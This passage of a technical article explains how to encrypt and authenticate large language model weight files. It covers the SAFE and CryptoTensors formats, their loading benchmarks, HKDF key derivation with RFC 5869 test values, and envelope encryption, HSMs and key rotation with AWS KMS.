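This is the correct accumulator for a file with the old block 5 and the new block 9, a combination that the developer never saved. The intruder can compute it because SAFE stores the accumulators unencrypted. Developers of AI models can easily avoid the problem by writing each checkpoint as a new file, as they normally do. SAFE then derives a new key from a new random value, and no block from an older file will decrypt with it.

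### Restoring a complete old file

None of these checks stops an intruder from replacing the whole file with an older version, because the loading program checks only what is inside the file, and the older file is genuine. Sullivan lists whole-file replacement among the attacks that SAFE does not detect. An intruder might want the older version because it has a known weakness that the developer has since fixed.

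To detect the replacement, the loading program has to learn from somewhere else which version to expect, and the intruder must not be able to change that information. There are several ways to do this:

- The developer publishes a signed list of current versions. The list needs an expiry date, or the intruder could restore an old list along with the old model.
- Each server remembers the highest version it has loaded and refuses anything lower. This doesn't help a new server, which has nothing to remember.
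- The developer withdraws the key to the old version, so that servers can no longer decrypt it.

Operators sometimes deliberately go back to an older model when a new release causes problems, so whichever defence they choose has to let an authorized person do this.

SAFE is still a proposal. Its March 2026 draft had an expiry date of 16 September 2026, so developers should treat it as a well-documented design, not a settled standard.

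### The space that tags take up

The 140 GB file needs 133,515 blocks of 1 MiB, the last of them partly full. At 16 bytes per tag, that is

133,515 × 16 bytes ≈ 2.1 MB

or about 0.0015 per cent of the file. Smaller blocks need more tags, and a format that stores random nonces needs another 12 bytes for each block.

| Block size | Blocks in 140 GB | Tags | Tags and stored nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
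| 16 KiB | 8,544,922 | 137 MB | 239 MB |
| 64 KiB | 2,136,231 | 34 MB | 60 MB |
| 1 MiB | 133,515 | 2.1 MB | 3.7 MB |
| 64 MiB | 2,087 | 33 kB | 58 kB |

SAFE permits only the two smallest sizes in the table. Even at 16 KiB the overhead is below 0.2 per cent, so storage is hardly a reason to prefer big blocks. Block size has more effect on reading. A program that needs an 8,192-byte tensor from a 1 MiB block has to read and decrypt 128 times that much data. But the waste is small for large matrices, which make up nearly all of a language model.

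A bigger concern for developers who use SAFE is its default encoding, which writes the encrypted data as printable text and takes four characters for every three bytes. The 140 GB file would grow to about 187 GB, before counting line breaks. SAFE also has binary layouts, but Sullivan makes support for them optional.

### CryptoTensors: one key for each tensor

CryptoTensors, which Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025, uses the tensors themselves as blocks. To save a model, the program takes these steps:

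1. It generates a random data key and a nonce for each tensor, and encrypts the tensor.
2. It wraps each data key, meaning that it encrypts it under a master key.
3. It writes the wrapped data keys, nonces and tags into the safetensors header.
4. It adds the address from which a loading program can fetch the keys, and a policy on who may have them.
5. It signs the header and writes the file.

For each tensor, the header gains a nonce, a tag and a 32-byte wrapped key, plus the nonce and tag from wrapping that key. Those 88 bytes become 124 characters when written as text. Zhu and colleagues measured the total increase, including field names and punctuation, at about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 707 tensors.

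Because the extra data is all in the header, each encrypted tensor keeps its original length and offsets within the data. Existing safetensors programs can still open the file, but an operator who forgets to install CryptoTensors gets no error message. The program loads the ciphertext as if it were weights, and the model produces nonsense.

The signed header replaces the block numbers and the final marker. It ties each tensor name to a position, a wrapped key and a tag, so a swapped tensor fails authentication because it is checked with the wrong key. A tensor from an older checkpoint also fails, since every save uses new random keys. A complete old file still passes, as it does with SAFE.

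An intruder could get a false model past the loading procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe in two other ways. If the field that describes the keys is missing from the header, the program treats the file as an unencrypted model. An intruder could therefore replace the encrypted model with an unencrypted one, and the program would load it without checking any signature. The program also uses the header to find the key for checking the signature, so an intruder could sign their own model and put the address of their own key in its header. To prevent both attacks, the operator has to configure the server in advance with the developer's public key and an instruction to refuse unencrypted files.

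If each tensor has its own data key, no data key encrypts two messages, so nonces can't repeat under the same key. Separate data keys don't divide up access to the model, because the loading program receives the master key, which can unwrap them all. A developer who wanted to give a customer only some of the tensors would need more than one master key, or a key service that unwraps the data keys individually.

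CryptoTensors decrypts a tensor only when a program first accesses it, which preserves lazy loading for whole tensors. But one tag covers the entire tensor, so a process that needs an eighth of a matrix still has to decrypt all of it. If eight GPUs share a model and a separate process loads each one's part from the file, the server does up to eight times as much decryption. Smaller units with their own tags would solve this problem. The released library, CryptoTensors 0.2.3, includes a function that computes a separate nonce for each numbered chunk of a tensor.

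### What the header still reveals

The readable names and shapes in a CryptoTensors header can be enough to identify the model. One of the tensors that Zhu and colleagues timed has the shape [151936, 1024], where the first number is the vocabulary size and the second is the width of the network. A thief could look up both numbers in a list of published models. If a company had secretly fine-tuned an open model, the header would reveal which one it started from.

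The header also contains the address of the key service and the text of the access policy. A thief could use these to learn where to attack next and what conditions a server has to meet. If the developer has encrypted only some of the tensors, the header shows which ones.

The cloud company CoreWeave has a rival format called Tensorizer, which encrypts models in chunks and is designed to load them quickly from cloud storage. Zhu and colleagues criticize it for using its own file format and offering little key management. They didn't test it, so their results don't show which of the two is faster.

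### Saving and loading six models

Zhu and colleagues tested their prototype on six models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They encrypted every tensor with AES-256-GCM and averaged the results of the saving and loading tests over 20 runs.

Saving the 32B model from PyTorch took 76.9 seconds without encryption and 150.4 seconds with it. Peak memory rose from about twice the size of the model to three times, because the program keeps the encrypted copies of the tensors until it has finished writing. If the 140 GB model followed the same pattern, saving it with encryption would need about 420 GB of memory.

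They then loaded the models in two common inference programs, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. Times are in seconds:

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted | vLLM slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.2× |
| 1.7B | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 10.5× |
| 4B | 2.6 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 10.8× |
| 8B | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 | 15.6× |
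| 14B | 9.6 | 50.2 | 3.1 | 61.9 | 20.1× |
| 32B | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 | 14.6× |

The paper's text gives an average slowdown of about 8 times for vLLM, but the slowdowns in its table average 13 times. The text also gives a loading time of 3.5 seconds for the smallest model, while the table gives 2.1 seconds. The two may come from different runs. The table is more detailed, so 13 is the better figure to use.

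The prototype loads encrypted weights at about 0.6 GB per second in both programs, so the 140 GB model would take about four minutes to load. The slowdown from encryption looks worse in vLLM only because vLLM loads unencrypted files faster.

Once the model is running, encryption makes practically no difference. The 32B model produced 10.3 tokens per second in Transformers without encryption and 10.4 with it, and in vLLM the figures were 43.1 and 42.9. GPU memory use didn't change either. This is expected, since by then the weights are in the GPU as plaintext.

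### Where the loading time goes

Very little of the delay comes from the cipher. Zhu and colleagues broke down the loading of one tensor of about 300 MiB, which took 0.41 seconds in PyTorch:

| Step | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the ciphertext into a buffer | 0.185 s | 45.2% |
| Decrypting | 0.055 s | 13.5% |
| Handing the result to Python | 0.168 s | 41.1% |

Saving follows the same pattern. Encryption added 0.21 seconds for this tensor, and copying accounted for 78 per cent of that.

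The decryption step ran at about 5.6 GB per second, so the whole 140 GB file would take 25 seconds. If eight processor cores could each keep up that speed, it would take about three seconds. A better program could therefore remove most of the delay without weakening the encryption. The released version, CryptoTensors 0.2.3, already lets several threads share a key, so the prototype's timings may not apply to it.

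The unencrypted times are also somewhat suspect. Zhu and colleagues kept the models on a 7,200 rpm hard disk to make the tests realistic. Yet in a test of loading alone, ordinary safetensors loaded the 32B model, about 65 GB, into PyTorch in 1.6 seconds. That is more than 40 GB per second, while a hard disk of this kind reads about a quarter of a gigabyte per second. The file must already have been in the operating system's memory, probably from an earlier run. The paper's most alarming number, a loading time 60 times longer with encryption, comes from the same test, so it compares decrypting the weights with reading them from memory rather than from disk.

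A server that has just started has nothing in memory, so it must read all 65 GB from that disk, which would take more than four minutes. The 104 seconds that encryption added in vLLM would lengthen this by about 40 per cent. The delay could be smaller still if the program decrypted one tensor while reading the next. With fast solid-state drives, the slowdown would be closer to those in the table.

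Loading is also only part of starting a server. After vLLM had loaded the 32B model, it needed another 218 seconds to produce its first token, with or without encryption. Encryption therefore increased the total startup time by 46 per cent, from 226 to 330 seconds. This is trivial for a server that runs for a week, but it would matter to a company that starts servers whenever demand rises and shuts them down an hour later.

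### Encrypting only some of the tensors

CryptoTensors lets a developer leave part of a model unencrypted to reduce delays. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, which has 399 tensors, by encrypting random selections of different sizes. Encrypting 10 per cent of the tensors made saving the model only about 5 per cent slower. They suggest that developers could encrypt just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts and still have strong confidentiality.

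The experiment supports only the claim about speed. It did not measure how much of a model's ability a person could recover from a partly encrypted copy.

Encrypting only some tensors of a fine-tuned public model makes sense if they include every tensor that the fine-tuning changed. Anyone can already download the rest, and a thief who filled the gaps with the original public tensors would only have the public model. However, fine-tuning often changes all the layers a little. In that case, leaving some of them unencrypted exposes part of the private work, and possibly traces of the medical or legal records that the developer trained on.

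If a developer trained the model from scratch, however, every unencrypted tensor gives the thief something new. Zhu and colleagues point to research on model compression suggesting that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of a model's ability. Encrypting only those weights would leave the thief with a bad model, but the fewer weights are missing, the easier they are to replace.

A thief missing a single 16-bit weight could test all 65,536 possible values in under two hours, at a tenth of a second each. CryptoTensors encrypts whole tensors, which are far too big to guess. The thief could instead train replacements by keeping the stolen weights fixed and adjusting the missing ones until the model predicted ordinary text well. With most of the weights already in place, this should take much less compute than training a model from scratch. How much less is hard to say without trying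 it, and would depend on which tensors were missing and what data the thief had.

The number of encrypted tensors is also a poor measure of how much of the model is protected. Each of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B has 11 tensors. Four of those are short lists of at most 4,096 numbers, while the large matrices have tens of millions. A random tenth of the tensors would include about 15 of these short lists, and encrypting those protects almost nothing.

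A useful test would give an attacker the unencrypted tensors, some public text and a fixed computing budget, then compare the repaired model with the original. Unless the repaired model performs much worse, a developer who trained a model from scratch should encrypt all of it. Decrypting the full 140 GB takes about 25 seconds of cipher time, so removing the unnecessary copies would save much more time than leaving weights unencrypted.

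## Deriving many keys from one master key with HKDF

If a developer encrypts every model file under one key, a single repeated nonce may let an intruder forge tags for every file, and all the files count towards the same nonce limit. A server that runs one small model would also need the key to every model the company owns.

The developer could generate a random key for each file, but would then have to store all those keys. A key derivation function avoids most of that storage because it can compute any number of keys from one master key and recompute them whenever the program needs them.

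Hugo Krawczyk, a cryptographer then at IBM, designed the key derivation function HKDF. *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)* (Krawczyk and Eronen, 2010) specifies it as RFC 5869, an Internet Engineering Task Force document. *Cryptographic Extraction and Key Derivation* (Krawczyk, 2010) gives the reasoning behind it and the proofs.

### Extract, then expand

HKDF is built entirely from HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a value of fixed length. HMAC hashes the message together with the key, then hashes the result together with the key. With SHA-256 as the hash function, the value is 32 bytes long, the same length as an AES-256 key. Someone without the HMAC key can't tell the value from random bytes.

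The extract step uses HMAC once, to turn the input key into a pseudorandom key (PRK):

PRK = HMAC(salt, input key)

The expand step then produces output in blocks, starting from an empty T(0):

T(i) = HMAC(PRK, T(i−1) ‖ info ‖ i)

The program joins T(1), T(2) and so on, and keeps as many bytes as it needs. The counter i is a single byte, so the output can't exceed 255 blocks. With SHA-256 that is 255 × 32 = 8,160 bytes, enough for 255 AES-256 keys. The limit applies to each call, and a call with a different info value starts again from T(1).

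Extraction is for secrets that are hard to guess but don't look random. Suppose a developer makes a master key from a hardware noise source that delivers 512 bytes at a time, with patterns that an attacker could partly predict. The source has min-entropy m if no output has a probability above 2⁻ᵐ. As long as m is large enough, extraction condenses the 512 bytes into 32 bytes that look uniformly random.

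The salt is a random value that can be public, which makes it much easier to obtain than a random value that must stay secret, as the PRK must. Krawczyk points out that for any fixed extraction function, someone could construct an unpredictable source that still gives badly skewed output. A random salt, chosen independently of the source, prevents this. If the program supplies no salt, HKDF uses a string of zeros, which gives a weaker guarantee.

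Expansion makes separate keys for separate jobs. The info field describes what each key is for, and a different description gives an unrelated key.

A program may skip the extract step and use its master key as the PRK if that key is already uniformly random, for example 32 bytes from the operating system's random number generator. It should not skip extraction for a secret from a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, because that secret has mathematical structure and is not uniformly random. Krawczyk and Eronen also advise against skipping the expand step and encrypting with the PRK itself, since info would then have no effect on the key.

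Most key derivation standards in 2010 did not separate the two steps. Krawczyk objected that they rely on the hash function behaving like a perfectly random function, even when the input key is uniformly random and a weaker assumption would be enough.

### The first test case

RFC 5869 includes worked examples, so that programmers can check their code. The first uses SHA-256 and asks for 42 bytes of output:

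| Input | Length | Value in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Input key | 22 bytes | 0b, repeated 22 times |
| Salt | 13 bytes | 00 01 02 … 0c |
| info | 10 bytes | f0 f1 f2 … f9 |

The extract step runs HMAC with the salt as its key and the 22 bytes as its message. The result is the PRK:

077709362c2e32df0ddc3f0dc47bba63
90b6c73bb50f9c3122ec844ad7c2b3e5

Since 42 bytes is more than one block of 32, the expand step needs two. For T(1), the message is the 10 bytes of info followed by the byte 01, and the result is

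3cb25f25faacd57a90434f64d0362f2a
2d2d0a90cf1a5a4c5db02d56ecc4c5bf

The message for T(2) is the 32 bytes of T(1), then info, then the byte 02, for 43 bytes in total. The program keeps the first 10 bytes of the result, 34007208d5b887185865, and discards the other 22.

The third test case has the same input key but no salt and no info. Its PRK begins with 19ef24a3 instead of 07770936. The extract step does not use info, so this difference comes from the salt alone.

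The test also catches a program that starts the counter at 0, as in Krawczyk's paper, instead of at 1, as in the RFC. Such a program would derive good keys, but they would not open any file encrypted by a program that follows the RFC.

### Thirty keys for thirty shards

Take the 140 GB model in 30 shards, and call it model A, version 3. The developer has a random 32-byte master key and puts four fields into info: the purpose ("weights"), the model, the version and the shard number. The key for shard 7 is then

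PRK = HMAC(salt, master key)
key₇ = HMAC(PRK, "weights", "A", "3", "7" ‖ 1)

Each key fits into one block, so deriving all 30 keys takes 31 runs of HMAC, one to extract and 30 to expand. This takes a tiny fraction of a second, while decrypting the weights takes about 25 seconds.

The developer could instead generate 960 bytes with one HKDF call and split them into 30 keys. This is safe as long as the pieces don't overlap, but it is less convenient because each block depends on the one before. A server that needs only the key for shard 30 would have to compute all the others first. Giving each of a model's 707 tensors its own key would take 22,624 bytes, well over the limit for one call.

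Putting the version into info also helps against an attack from the previous section, in which an intruder replaces a complete model file with an older one. A server configured for version 3 derives the key for version 3, so the tag check on a version 2 file fails. This works only if the server gets the version number from its own configuration. If it reads the number from the file, it will derive the older version's key and the check will pass.

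### Two shards with the same key

The formula above leaves open how to turn four fields into one string of bytes. The obvious way is to write them one after another, and it goes wrong:

| | Version 1, shard 12 | Version 11, shard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields joined directly | weightsA112 | weightsA112 |
| Fields with length prefixes | 7:weights 1:A 1:1 2:12 | 7:weights 1:A 2:11 1:2 |

In the first row, the two shards have the same info and therefore the same key. Such collisions are common. Shards 11 to 19 of version 1 share their keys with shards 1 to 9 of version 11, and shards 21 to 29 share theirs with shards 1 to 9 of version 12. By the twelfth version, 18 of the 30 original shards no longer have a unique key.

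The harm from this depends on how the nonces are chosen. A developer who believes that every key encrypts only one file may reasonably use block numbers, starting from zero in each file, as nonces. Two files with the same key then share a keystream. Random nonces would avoid that, but a thief who obtained the key to one file could still decrypt the other.

Length prefixes solve the problem. In the second row of the table, the number before each colon stands for a byte that gives the length of the field that follows (the colons and spaces are only for readability). A program reading from the left can always find where each field ends, so two different lists of fields can't produce the same bytes. Storing the version and shard numbers in a fixed 4 bytes each would also work.

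*Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (Chen, 2022), the NIST guide known as SP 800-108, requires an encoding that turns every combination of fields into a unique string. It separates two of the fields with a zero byte, and allows a length field instead. A separator is reliable only if it can't occur inside a field. If the separator is a hyphen, for instance, model "A-2" in version "1" and model "A" in version "2-1" both become "A-2-1".

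HKDF doesn't include the output length in its calculation, so if one program asks for 32 bytes and another asks for 64 with the same info, the first 32 bytes are identical. The two programs might then use the same key for different jobs without anyone noticing. Krawczyk and Eronen suggest adding the length to info where this matters. They also require info to be independent of the input key, so a developer shouldn't put a fingerprint of the master key in it.

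### What a leaked key exposes

Krawczyk defines the security of a key derivation function as a game:

1. The attacker receives the salt and whatever is publicly known about the input key.
2. They name any info values they like and receive the derived keys.
3. They choose a new info value, and receive either the real key for it or random bytes of the same length, depending on a coin toss.
4. They may ask for more keys, though not for that one again.
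5. They guess which of the two they received.

The function is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power wins with a probability much above one half.

In the 30-shard example, a thief who has stolen 29 of the keys is in the attacker's position. If HKDF is secure, they can't distinguish the thirtieth key from random bytes, let alone compute it. They also can't recover the master key or the PRK, since either would let them compute the thirtieth key. One leaked shard key therefore exposes one shard, about 4.7 GB of weights, and leaves the other 29 as safe as before.

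Krawczyk proves this assuming that HMAC is a good extractor for the given input key and that its output under a secret key looks random. If an attacker's advantage is at most ε₁ against the extract step and ε₂ against the expand step, it is at most ε₁ + ε₂ against the whole function. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 meets these conditions, and Krawczyk and Eronen say that the analysis depends heavily on the strength of the hash function.

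A thief with the master key, however, can compute every key derived from it, since the salt is normally public and info consists of names and numbers that are easy to find or guess. A stolen PRK likewise exposes every key derived from the same master key and salt. A careful program erases the master key and the PRK from memory once it has derived the keys it needs.

Separate shard keys are less useful than they sound on an inference server. The server needs all 30 shards to run the model, so it has all 30 keys, and an intruder there can take the lot. It is more useful to separate one model or version from the next. Chen describes a hierarchy that does this, in which derived keys serve as the input for further derivation:

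version key = HMAC(PRK, "version key", "A", "3" ‖ 1)
key₇ = HMAC(version key, "weights", "7" ‖ 1)

The developer keeps the master key on a well-guarded machine and sends each server only the version key for the model it runs. The server derives the 30 shard keys itself. An intruder who steals the version key can decrypt all of version 3, but not version 4 or any other model. Chen adds that a key used for derivation must not be used for anything else, so the version key should not also encrypt a file.

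### A new key for every file

HKDF always gives the same output for the same input, which can be dangerous when a program writes a file twice. Suppose a training job crashes while saving version 3, resumes from an earlier checkpoint and saves version 3 again with slightly different weights. Both saves use the same info, so they get the same keys. If the nonces also start from zero both times, the keystream repeats.

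Developers can prevent this by choosing a new random salt for every file and storing it unencrypted at the start of the file. The salt changes the PRK, so each file has its own key even when the info is identical. The nonce limit then applies to each file separately. A 4.7 GB shard in 64 KiB blocks needs about 72,000 nonces, far below the limit.

Google's open-source encryption library, Tink, has a mode for large files that works this way. Google specifies these steps:

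1. The program picks a random salt, as long as the key it is about to derive (16 or 32 bytes), and a random 7-byte nonce prefix.
2. It runs HKDF with the long-lived key as input and the file's associated data as info. The output is the key for this file.
3. It splits the file into segments and encrypts each with AES-GCM, building the nonces from the prefix as in STREAM.
4. It puts the salt and prefix into a header of 24 or 40 bytes at the start of the file.

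The associated data goes only into the key derivation. If a loading program supplies the wrong model name, it derives the wrong key, and the first segment fails its tag check. The advice about length prefixes applies here too, because the developer joins the fields into one string of associated data.

*Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library* (Hoang and Shen, 2020) explains why Google added key derivation to STREAM. A 7-byte prefix is too short to choose at random under one key, so developers would have had to use counters, which can be impractical to synchronize across busy servers. Deriving a key for each file lets prefixes repeat safely, as long as the keys differ.

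Deriving keys with HKDF greatly raises the limit of about 5,800 files under one key. In Tink with 128-bit derived keys, a nonce repeats dangerously only if the derived key and the nonce prefix, which together are 184 bits long, both repeat. Google's user guide *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* puts the capacity at 2⁶⁴ files. By the birthday estimate, the chance of a repeat among that many files is about 2⁻⁵⁷, so Google's figure is cautious.

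The guide's claim that Tink prevents an attacker from restoring an earlier version of a file is true only of single segments, which are protected because every save has a new key. A complete old file contains its own salt and prefix, so it will decrypt normally unless the developer put the version number into the associated data.

Hoang and Shen proved that the design is secure if AES-GCM and the derivation function are. The proof also covers an attacker who changes the salt in a file's header, because the attacker in their model may submit any salt and prefix for decryption. Security gets worse if the random number generator fails in such a way that the salt is still random but the prefix is always the same. They proposed deriving both the file key and the prefix from the master key, so that the salt and prefix together need only be unique. Google's current specification still uses the random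 prefix directly. It also warns that Tink may not be safe in a program that forks, because the operating system duplicates the running program and both copies might then produce the same "random" values.

The AWS Encryption SDK, a library from Amazon's cloud division, applies HKDF at a different point. According to AWS, the library by default generates a new random data key for every message, then derives the encryption key from it. If developers have the library cache and reuse a data key, derivation still gives each message a different encryption key. AWS says it includes HKDF to guard against accidental reuse and overuse of data keys, and it discourages the older settings that leave HKDF out.

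The library's settings differ in where the random value goes, as AWS documents in its algorithm reference:

| Design | Input key | Salt | info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tink | Long-lived key | 16 or 32 random bytes | Associated data |
| Encryption SDK, with key commitment | Data key | 32 random bytes | Algorithm number and "DERIVEKEY" |
| Encryption SDK, without key commitment | Data key | Zeros | Algorithm number and message ID |

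Both positions work when the input key is uniformly random, because changing either the salt or info gives an unrelated key. In the settings with key commitment, the library also derives a 32-byte commitment value with HKDF and checks it before decrypting, as SAFE does.

### Passwords need a slow hash first

HKDF can spread the unpredictability of a secret over many keys but can't add to it. Krawczyk and Eronen give passwords as the main example. A researcher who protects a copy of the model with a password of eight random lower-case letters is choosing from 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. HKDF will turn the password into a 32-byte key that looks as random as any other, but a thief can guess a password, run HKDF with the salt from the file and try the resulting key on one small block. The tag shows whether the guess was right. At a billion guesses per second, the thief would get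 through all the possibilities in three and a half minutes.

Krawczyk's analysis shows that if the core of the hash function behaves like a random function, the output of the extract step differs from uniform by at most q/2ᵐ, where m is the min-entropy of the input and q is the number of times the attacker computes that function. For a random 256-bit master key, this bound is negligible for any physically possible q. For the eight-letter password, m is about 38, so the bound guarantees nothing after about 2³⁸ computations.

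A password needs a function such as Argon2, which is deliberately slow and fills a large block of memory for each guess. If each guess needs 1 GB, a GPU with 80 GB of memory can work on no more than 80 at once. If the researcher sets Argon2 to take half a second per guess, one machine would need about 3,300 years to try all 209 billion eight-letter passwords. A thief with a thousand machines would still finish in a little over three years, so eight letters are not enough for a valuable model. Each additional random letter multiplies the work by 26.

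The program runs Argon2 once on the password and a random salt, then gives the 32-byte result to HKDF, which derives the 30 shard keys. The researcher therefore waits half a second once instead of 30 times. Where no person has to remember the secret, as on an inference server, the developer should use 32 random bytes instead of a password.

RFC 5869 was published in 2010, before Argon2, and refers readers to an older standard, PKCS #5, for passwords. NIST's guide to deriving storage keys from passwords dates from the same year, and NIST decided in May 2023 to revise it.

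### HKDF and the NIST guides

Chen's SP 800-108 covers only the expand step, so the input key must already be uniformly random. In the simplest of its methods, counter mode, each block of output is

K(i) = PRF(input key, i ‖ label ‖ 0 ‖ context ‖ L)

PRF is a pseudorandom function such as HMAC. The label and context serve the same purpose as HKDF's info input, and L is the output length, which HKDF does not include in its HMAC input. No block depends on the one before, so a program can compute the thirtieth without computing the first 29. Chen also describes a feedback mode, which is close to HKDF's expand step.

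SP 800-108 also allows CMAC, a function built from AES, in place of HMAC. This suits devices that have AES but no hash function. However, Chen warns that if the input is longer than one AES block, someone who knows the input key and can choose enough of the other input may be able to force the output to a value they picked in advance. The Go standard library (2024) uses CMAC in counter mode for XAES-256-GCM, one of the long-nonce designs that NIST is considering. It avoids this problem because the counter, label, zero byte and context add up to exactly 16 bytes, or one block.

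*Recommendation for Key-Derivation Methods in Key-Establishment Schemes* (SP 800-56C; Barker, Chen and Davis, 2020) is a second NIST guide, for secrets that two parties have agreed on by key exchange. It covers extraction as well as expansion because such secrets aren't uniformly random. A developer who generates a random master key doesn't need this guide to derive shard keys, though it may apply when a server and a key service set up an encrypted connection to transfer that master key. According to a January 2026 note, NIST has decided to revise the guide.

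## Storing, wrapping and replacing keys

Any machine that computes shard keys with HKDF must hold the master key or a key derived from it. Envelope encryption avoids this by having a separate service generate each data key at random and wrap it under a master key that stays inside the service. The wrapped key is stored with the file. CryptoTensors also wraps its data keys, but it gives the master key to every program that loads the file.

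### Envelope encryption step by step

AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service, is a typical example. It calls its master keys "KMS keys". AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the reference page for the main call, describes the pattern. For shard 7 of model A, version 3, it works like this:

1. The program that writes the shard sends a GenerateDataKey request. The request names a KMS key, asks for a 256-bit data key and carries an encryption context, which is a set of readable labels such as "model: A, version: 3, shard: 7".
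2. KMS checks that the caller has permission, generates 32 random bytes and returns them twice, once in plain form and once wrapped under the KMS key.
3. The program encrypts the weights with the plain key, then erases that key from memory.
4. It stores the wrapped key with the ciphertext.
5. When a server needs the model, its loading program sends the wrapped key to KMS in a Decrypt request, with the same labels.
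6. KMS checks the caller's permission, unwraps the key and returns it.
7. The loading program decrypts the weights and erases the plain key.

The weights never go to KMS. The sample wrapped key on AWS's page is 167 bytes long, and its header lists AES-256-GCM as the cipher. Thirty such keys take up about 5 kB, compared with 140 GB for the weights.

The encryption context is associated data for the wrapped key. KMS rejects a Decrypt request if its labels differ from the originals, even in capitalization. Like associated data on the shard itself, this check stops an intruder from swapping shards, provided the server takes the labels from its own configuration. AWS warns that the labels may appear unencrypted in logs, so they are a bad place for the code name of an unannounced model.

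AWS KMS has separate permissions for GenerateDataKey and Decrypt. A machine that only writes checkpoints needs GenerateDataKey, an inference server needs Decrypt, and a training job that resumes from its own checkpoints needs both. A developer can also let another AWS account use a KMS key, such as that of a company hosting the model.

AWS records each request to decrypt a key in its CloudTrail log. If a hundred servers each load 30 shards, the log gains 3,000 Decrypt entries, and a thief who unwraps the same keys adds another 30. The thief's entries are easy to miss unless they come from an unusual account or at an unusual time. The log can't show what a caller did with a key after receiving it.

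With envelope encryption, a server needs the key management service (KMS) each time it starts. If the KMS is unreachable, servers that have already loaded the model keep running, but no new server can decrypt it.

### What a hardware security module adds

Key services normally keep their master keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a new draft of NIST's general guide to handling keys, SP 800-57, describes these devices. An HSM generates, stores and computes with keys inside a tamper-resistant case. Sensors detect changes in voltage or temperature that might indicate an attack, and the device erases its keys if someone tries to break in.

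The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades cryptographic modules from level 1 to level 4. A level 1 module needs no special physical protection and may be ordinary software. Level 2 requires seals or locks that show tampering. Level 3 modules should detect and respond to attempts to open them, and level 4 modules should erase their unencrypted keys as soon as anyone penetrates the case from any direction.

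Keeping the master key in a key management service (KMS) prevents anyone from copying it. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, customers receive their data keys but can't download the symmetric KMS keys that wrap them. An intruder has to ask KMS to unwrap each data key, which leaves a log entry, and the developer can stop further unwrapping by withdrawing the permission.

An HSM can't distinguish a permitted server's legitimate requests from those of an intruder who controls the server. An intruder on an inference server can send the same 30 Decrypt requests that the server sends when it starts, and KMS will return 30 data keys, 960 bytes in all, without the intruder needing access to the master key. Having the HSM decrypt the weights itself wouldn't help, because every server would have to send 140 GB through it and the weights would still come back as plaintext.

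Developers who don't want the cloud provider to control the master key can generate it in an HSM of their own. Barker and Barker describe three arrangements:

- **Bring your own key.** The developer sends the key to the provider in encrypted form, and the provider stores it.
- **Double key encryption.** The provider encrypts the key a second time before storing it, so using it takes both parties' keys.
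- **Hold your own key.** The developer keeps the key and sends the provider only data encrypted with it.

In all three, a cloud server that runs the model still needs the unencrypted data keys. Holding your own key protects weights in cloud storage from the provider, but not weights on the provider's GPUs.

### Derived keys or wrapped keys

Both methods give every shard its own key, but they behave differently when something goes wrong:

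| | Derived with HKDF | Random, then wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for 30 shards | Salts and names | About 5 kB of wrapped keys |
| Making one file unreadable | Not possible while the master key exists | Delete every copy of its wrapped key |
| Needed to recover a key | Master key, salt and names | Master key and the wrapped key |
| If the master key leaks | Exposes every key derived from it, now or later | Exposes every key whose wrapped copy the thief has |
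| Replacing the master key | Re-encrypt 140 GB | Rewrap 5 kB |

Revoking a single file is harder than the table suggests, because every backup of the file also contains the wrapped key. A developer who expects to revoke files one at a time should keep the wrapped keys in a small database instead.

That database needs its own backups. If a disk error destroys the 167 bytes that hold shard 7's key, the shard's 4.7 GB of weights are lost even though the master key is safe. AWS can't recover the key because it doesn't store or track data keys, according to an answer on its user forum to the question *Does the EBS Datakey is rotating*. Wrapped keys are ciphertext, so extra copies carry little risk of theft, but the developer has to find every copy to revoke access to a file.

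A leaked master key is about equally bad whether file keys are derived with HKDF or wrapped by a KMS, if the wrapped keys are stored beside the weights, because a thief who copies the weights gets the wrapped keys too. The designs differ more in how likely a leak is, since a program that runs HKDF usually has the master key in ordinary memory, while a KMS key stays inside the service.

The two methods work well together. The developer asks KMS for one random key per model version, and servers derive the 30 shard keys from it with HKDF. Loading the model then takes one Decrypt request instead of 30, and the developer can revoke a version by deleting one wrapped key. The derived shard keys also follow Barker and Barker's recommendation that a data key encrypt no more than a single file or disk sector, which limits what a leak exposes.

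### Rotating, rewrapping and re-encrypting

"We rotated the keys" can describe three different operations, and they don't give the same protection.

**Rotating the master key** gives the service a new secret for future wrapping. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, if a customer turns on automatic rotation, KMS creates new key material under the same key name every year by default. It keeps the old material to unwrap older data keys, so programs need no changes. Rotation leaves the data keys and the weights unchanged.

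**Rewrapping the data keys** means unwrapping each one and wrapping it again under a different master key. For the 140 GB model, this changes about 5 kB. AWS's ReEncrypt call does both steps inside the service, so the unencrypted data keys never appear on the developer's machines.

**Re-encrypting the weights** replaces the data keys themselves. A program decrypts the 140 GB, encrypts it under new data keys, writes new files and deletes the old ones. At one gigabit per second, this takes between 19 and 37 minutes, depending on how much reading and writing overlap.

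Suppose an intruder reads the data key for shard 7 from a server's memory but has not yet copied the shard. AWS says that rotation does not help in this case. Rewrapping doesn't help either, because it puts the same data key, which the intruder already has, in a new wrapper. Re-encrypting shard 7 under a new key helps, because the stolen key opens only the old ciphertext, but the developer has to delete that ciphertext everywhere, including backups and the disks of inference servers, before the intruder gets to it. If each shard has its own key, the developer has to re-encrypt only 4.7 GB, rather than the 140 GB that a single key for the whole version would require.

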